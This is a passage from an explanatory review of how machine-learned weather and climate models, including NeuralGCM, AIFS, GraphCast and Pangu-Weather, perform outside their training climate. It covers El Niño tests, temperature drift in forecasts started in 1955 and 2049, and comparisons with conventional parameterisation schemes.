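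NeuralGCM's simulated El Niño rainfall patterns had a correlation of 0.91 with observations, compared with an average of 0.84 for conventional models. Its typical error was 0.49 of the observed spatial variation, compared with 0.89 for conventional models. It did worse on the difference between El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña, making that difference too large. Its success with El Niño also did not carry over to uniform warming, under which the same version shifted the southern jet stream in the wrong direction.

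One reason may be that El Niño mostly warms the eastern Pacific, which is normally several degrees cooler than the west. The warmed water is unusual for its location but often no hotter than water elsewhere in the training data. Chen and colleagues note that sea temperature varies from year to year by rarely more than 2 K in most regions, and treat only +3 K and +4 K as clearly outside the training distribution. El Niño is therefore a good test of whether a model responds correctly when warm water moves, but a weaker test of how it handles the hottest atmospheric columns in a warmer world.

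### Weather forecasts from 1955 and 2049

Short forecasts can test a network in a different climate without a long simulation. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) tested three networks that replace a whole weather model, so they are not parameterisations. The networks, trained mainly on weather from 1979 to 2018, made a ten-day forecast from every day of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049. 1955 was about 1.4 K colder than 2023, and 2049 was about 1.5 K warmer.

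All three networks remained skilful in every climate, and their typical temperature errors in 2049 were similar to those in 2023. However, the global average temperature drifted during the forecasts:

| Starting year | AIFS, drift over ten days (K) | GraphCast, drift over ten days (K) | Pangu-Weather, drift over ten days (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 2023 | about 0 | about 0 | −0.3 |
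| 2049 | −0.4 | about 0 | −0.7 |

AIFS warmed in the cold climate and cooled in the warm one, as if pulled towards its training data. Pangu-Weather cooled everywhere, but by 0.4 K more in 2049 than in 2023, the same extra cooling as in AIFS. GraphCast cooled over land and warmed over the tropical oceans, and these errors offset each other in its average.

A drift of 0.4 K in ten days is more than a quarter of the temperature difference between 2023 and 2049. It did little damage here because every forecast started from a correct state, but a climate run is not reset in this way. Skill in ten-day forecasts is therefore weak evidence that a model will simulate a warm climate correctly, although the drift is a useful early warning.

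The references in this study also differ in quality. The 1955 reference is ERA5, which for that year uses about 5,000 land observations a day, compared with 10,000 to 20,000 for later decades. The 2049 reference is a simulation with a 9 km grid, made with a version of the European weather centre's model. AIFS and GraphCast had received extra training on data from the same family of models. Rackow and colleagues suspect this is why AIFS had smaller errors over the first two forecast days in 2049 than in 2023, so a reference can make a network look more accurate than it is if the network was trained on data from similar models.

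Unlike uniform warming, the simulated 2049 included a retreat of sea ice in the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, where the air had become much warmer. The networks received no information about sea ice, and all three cooled this region strongly, towards the temperatures of an ice-covered sea.

Researchers can also shift real weather by a simulated warming, as *CERA* suggests for obtaining warm inputs. Chen and colleagues describe one study that simulated a past heatwave in the conditions expected for 2050, about 1.4 K warmer, and another that removed about 1.3 K of warming from four heatwaves. The starting weather is real, but the correct response to the added warming is unknown. For a parameterisation, one could run a small cloud-resolving model on each shifted column to get a target, but that target would also be simulated. Shifting real weather also keeps today's sequence of weather, so it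 misses changes in how often each kind of weather occurs.

### Do conventional schemes face the same test?

Modellers tune conventional schemes to today's climate too, and nobody can check them in a warmer one either. Modellers usually trust these schemes because they contain physical laws. A conventional convection scheme, for example, uses temperature to calculate how much vapour air can hold in any climate. But other parts of these schemes are cruder. The one in ICON represents all the convective clouds in a grid cell by one updraught and one downdraught. Heuer and colleagues note that such schemes often rest on empirical relationships, which may also change with warming.

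Climate scientists judge a model's response to warming partly by comparing it with other models' responses. In the seven conventional models that Chen and colleagues used, average rainfall rose by 3.4% per degree of warming, with a standard deviation between models of about 0.2 percentage points. The northern jet stream moved towards the pole by 0.38 degrees of latitude per degree of warming, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. A learned scheme that gives 6% more rain per degree is suspect, but one whose jet moves half as far as the average is still within the normal range for these models.

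Agreement between conventional models can also be misleading, because the models share assumptions. Baxter and colleagues found that the upper tropical atmosphere warmed almost twice as fast in these models as in ERA5 between 1981 and 2014, although errors in ERA5 may explain part of the gap. One version of NeuralGCM came closer to the ERA5 rate. A test that treated the conventional models as the truth would count that difference from them as an error.

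Learned models often look better than conventional ones on today's climate. Most of the learned models in AIMIP had smaller average errors than the one conventional model that Henn and colleagues included. Landsberg and colleagues found that the variance in land temperature was three times as large among conventional models as among learned ones. But some of this advantage was built in, because the learned models were all trained on ERA5, which was also the reference. The learned models differed more than the conventional ones on how much the land warmed from 1981 to 2014. They ranged from a cooling of 0.28 K to a warming of 1.18 K, whereas 90% of the conventional simulations fell between 0.63 and 1.06 K of warming.

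Han and colleagues' comparison at +4 K also favours the learned scheme, because only their network was trained on the reference. It would be fairer to retune the conventional schemes to the reference's present climate first, then run both versions in its warm climate. If the conventional version did better, its built-in physics would be a likely reason.
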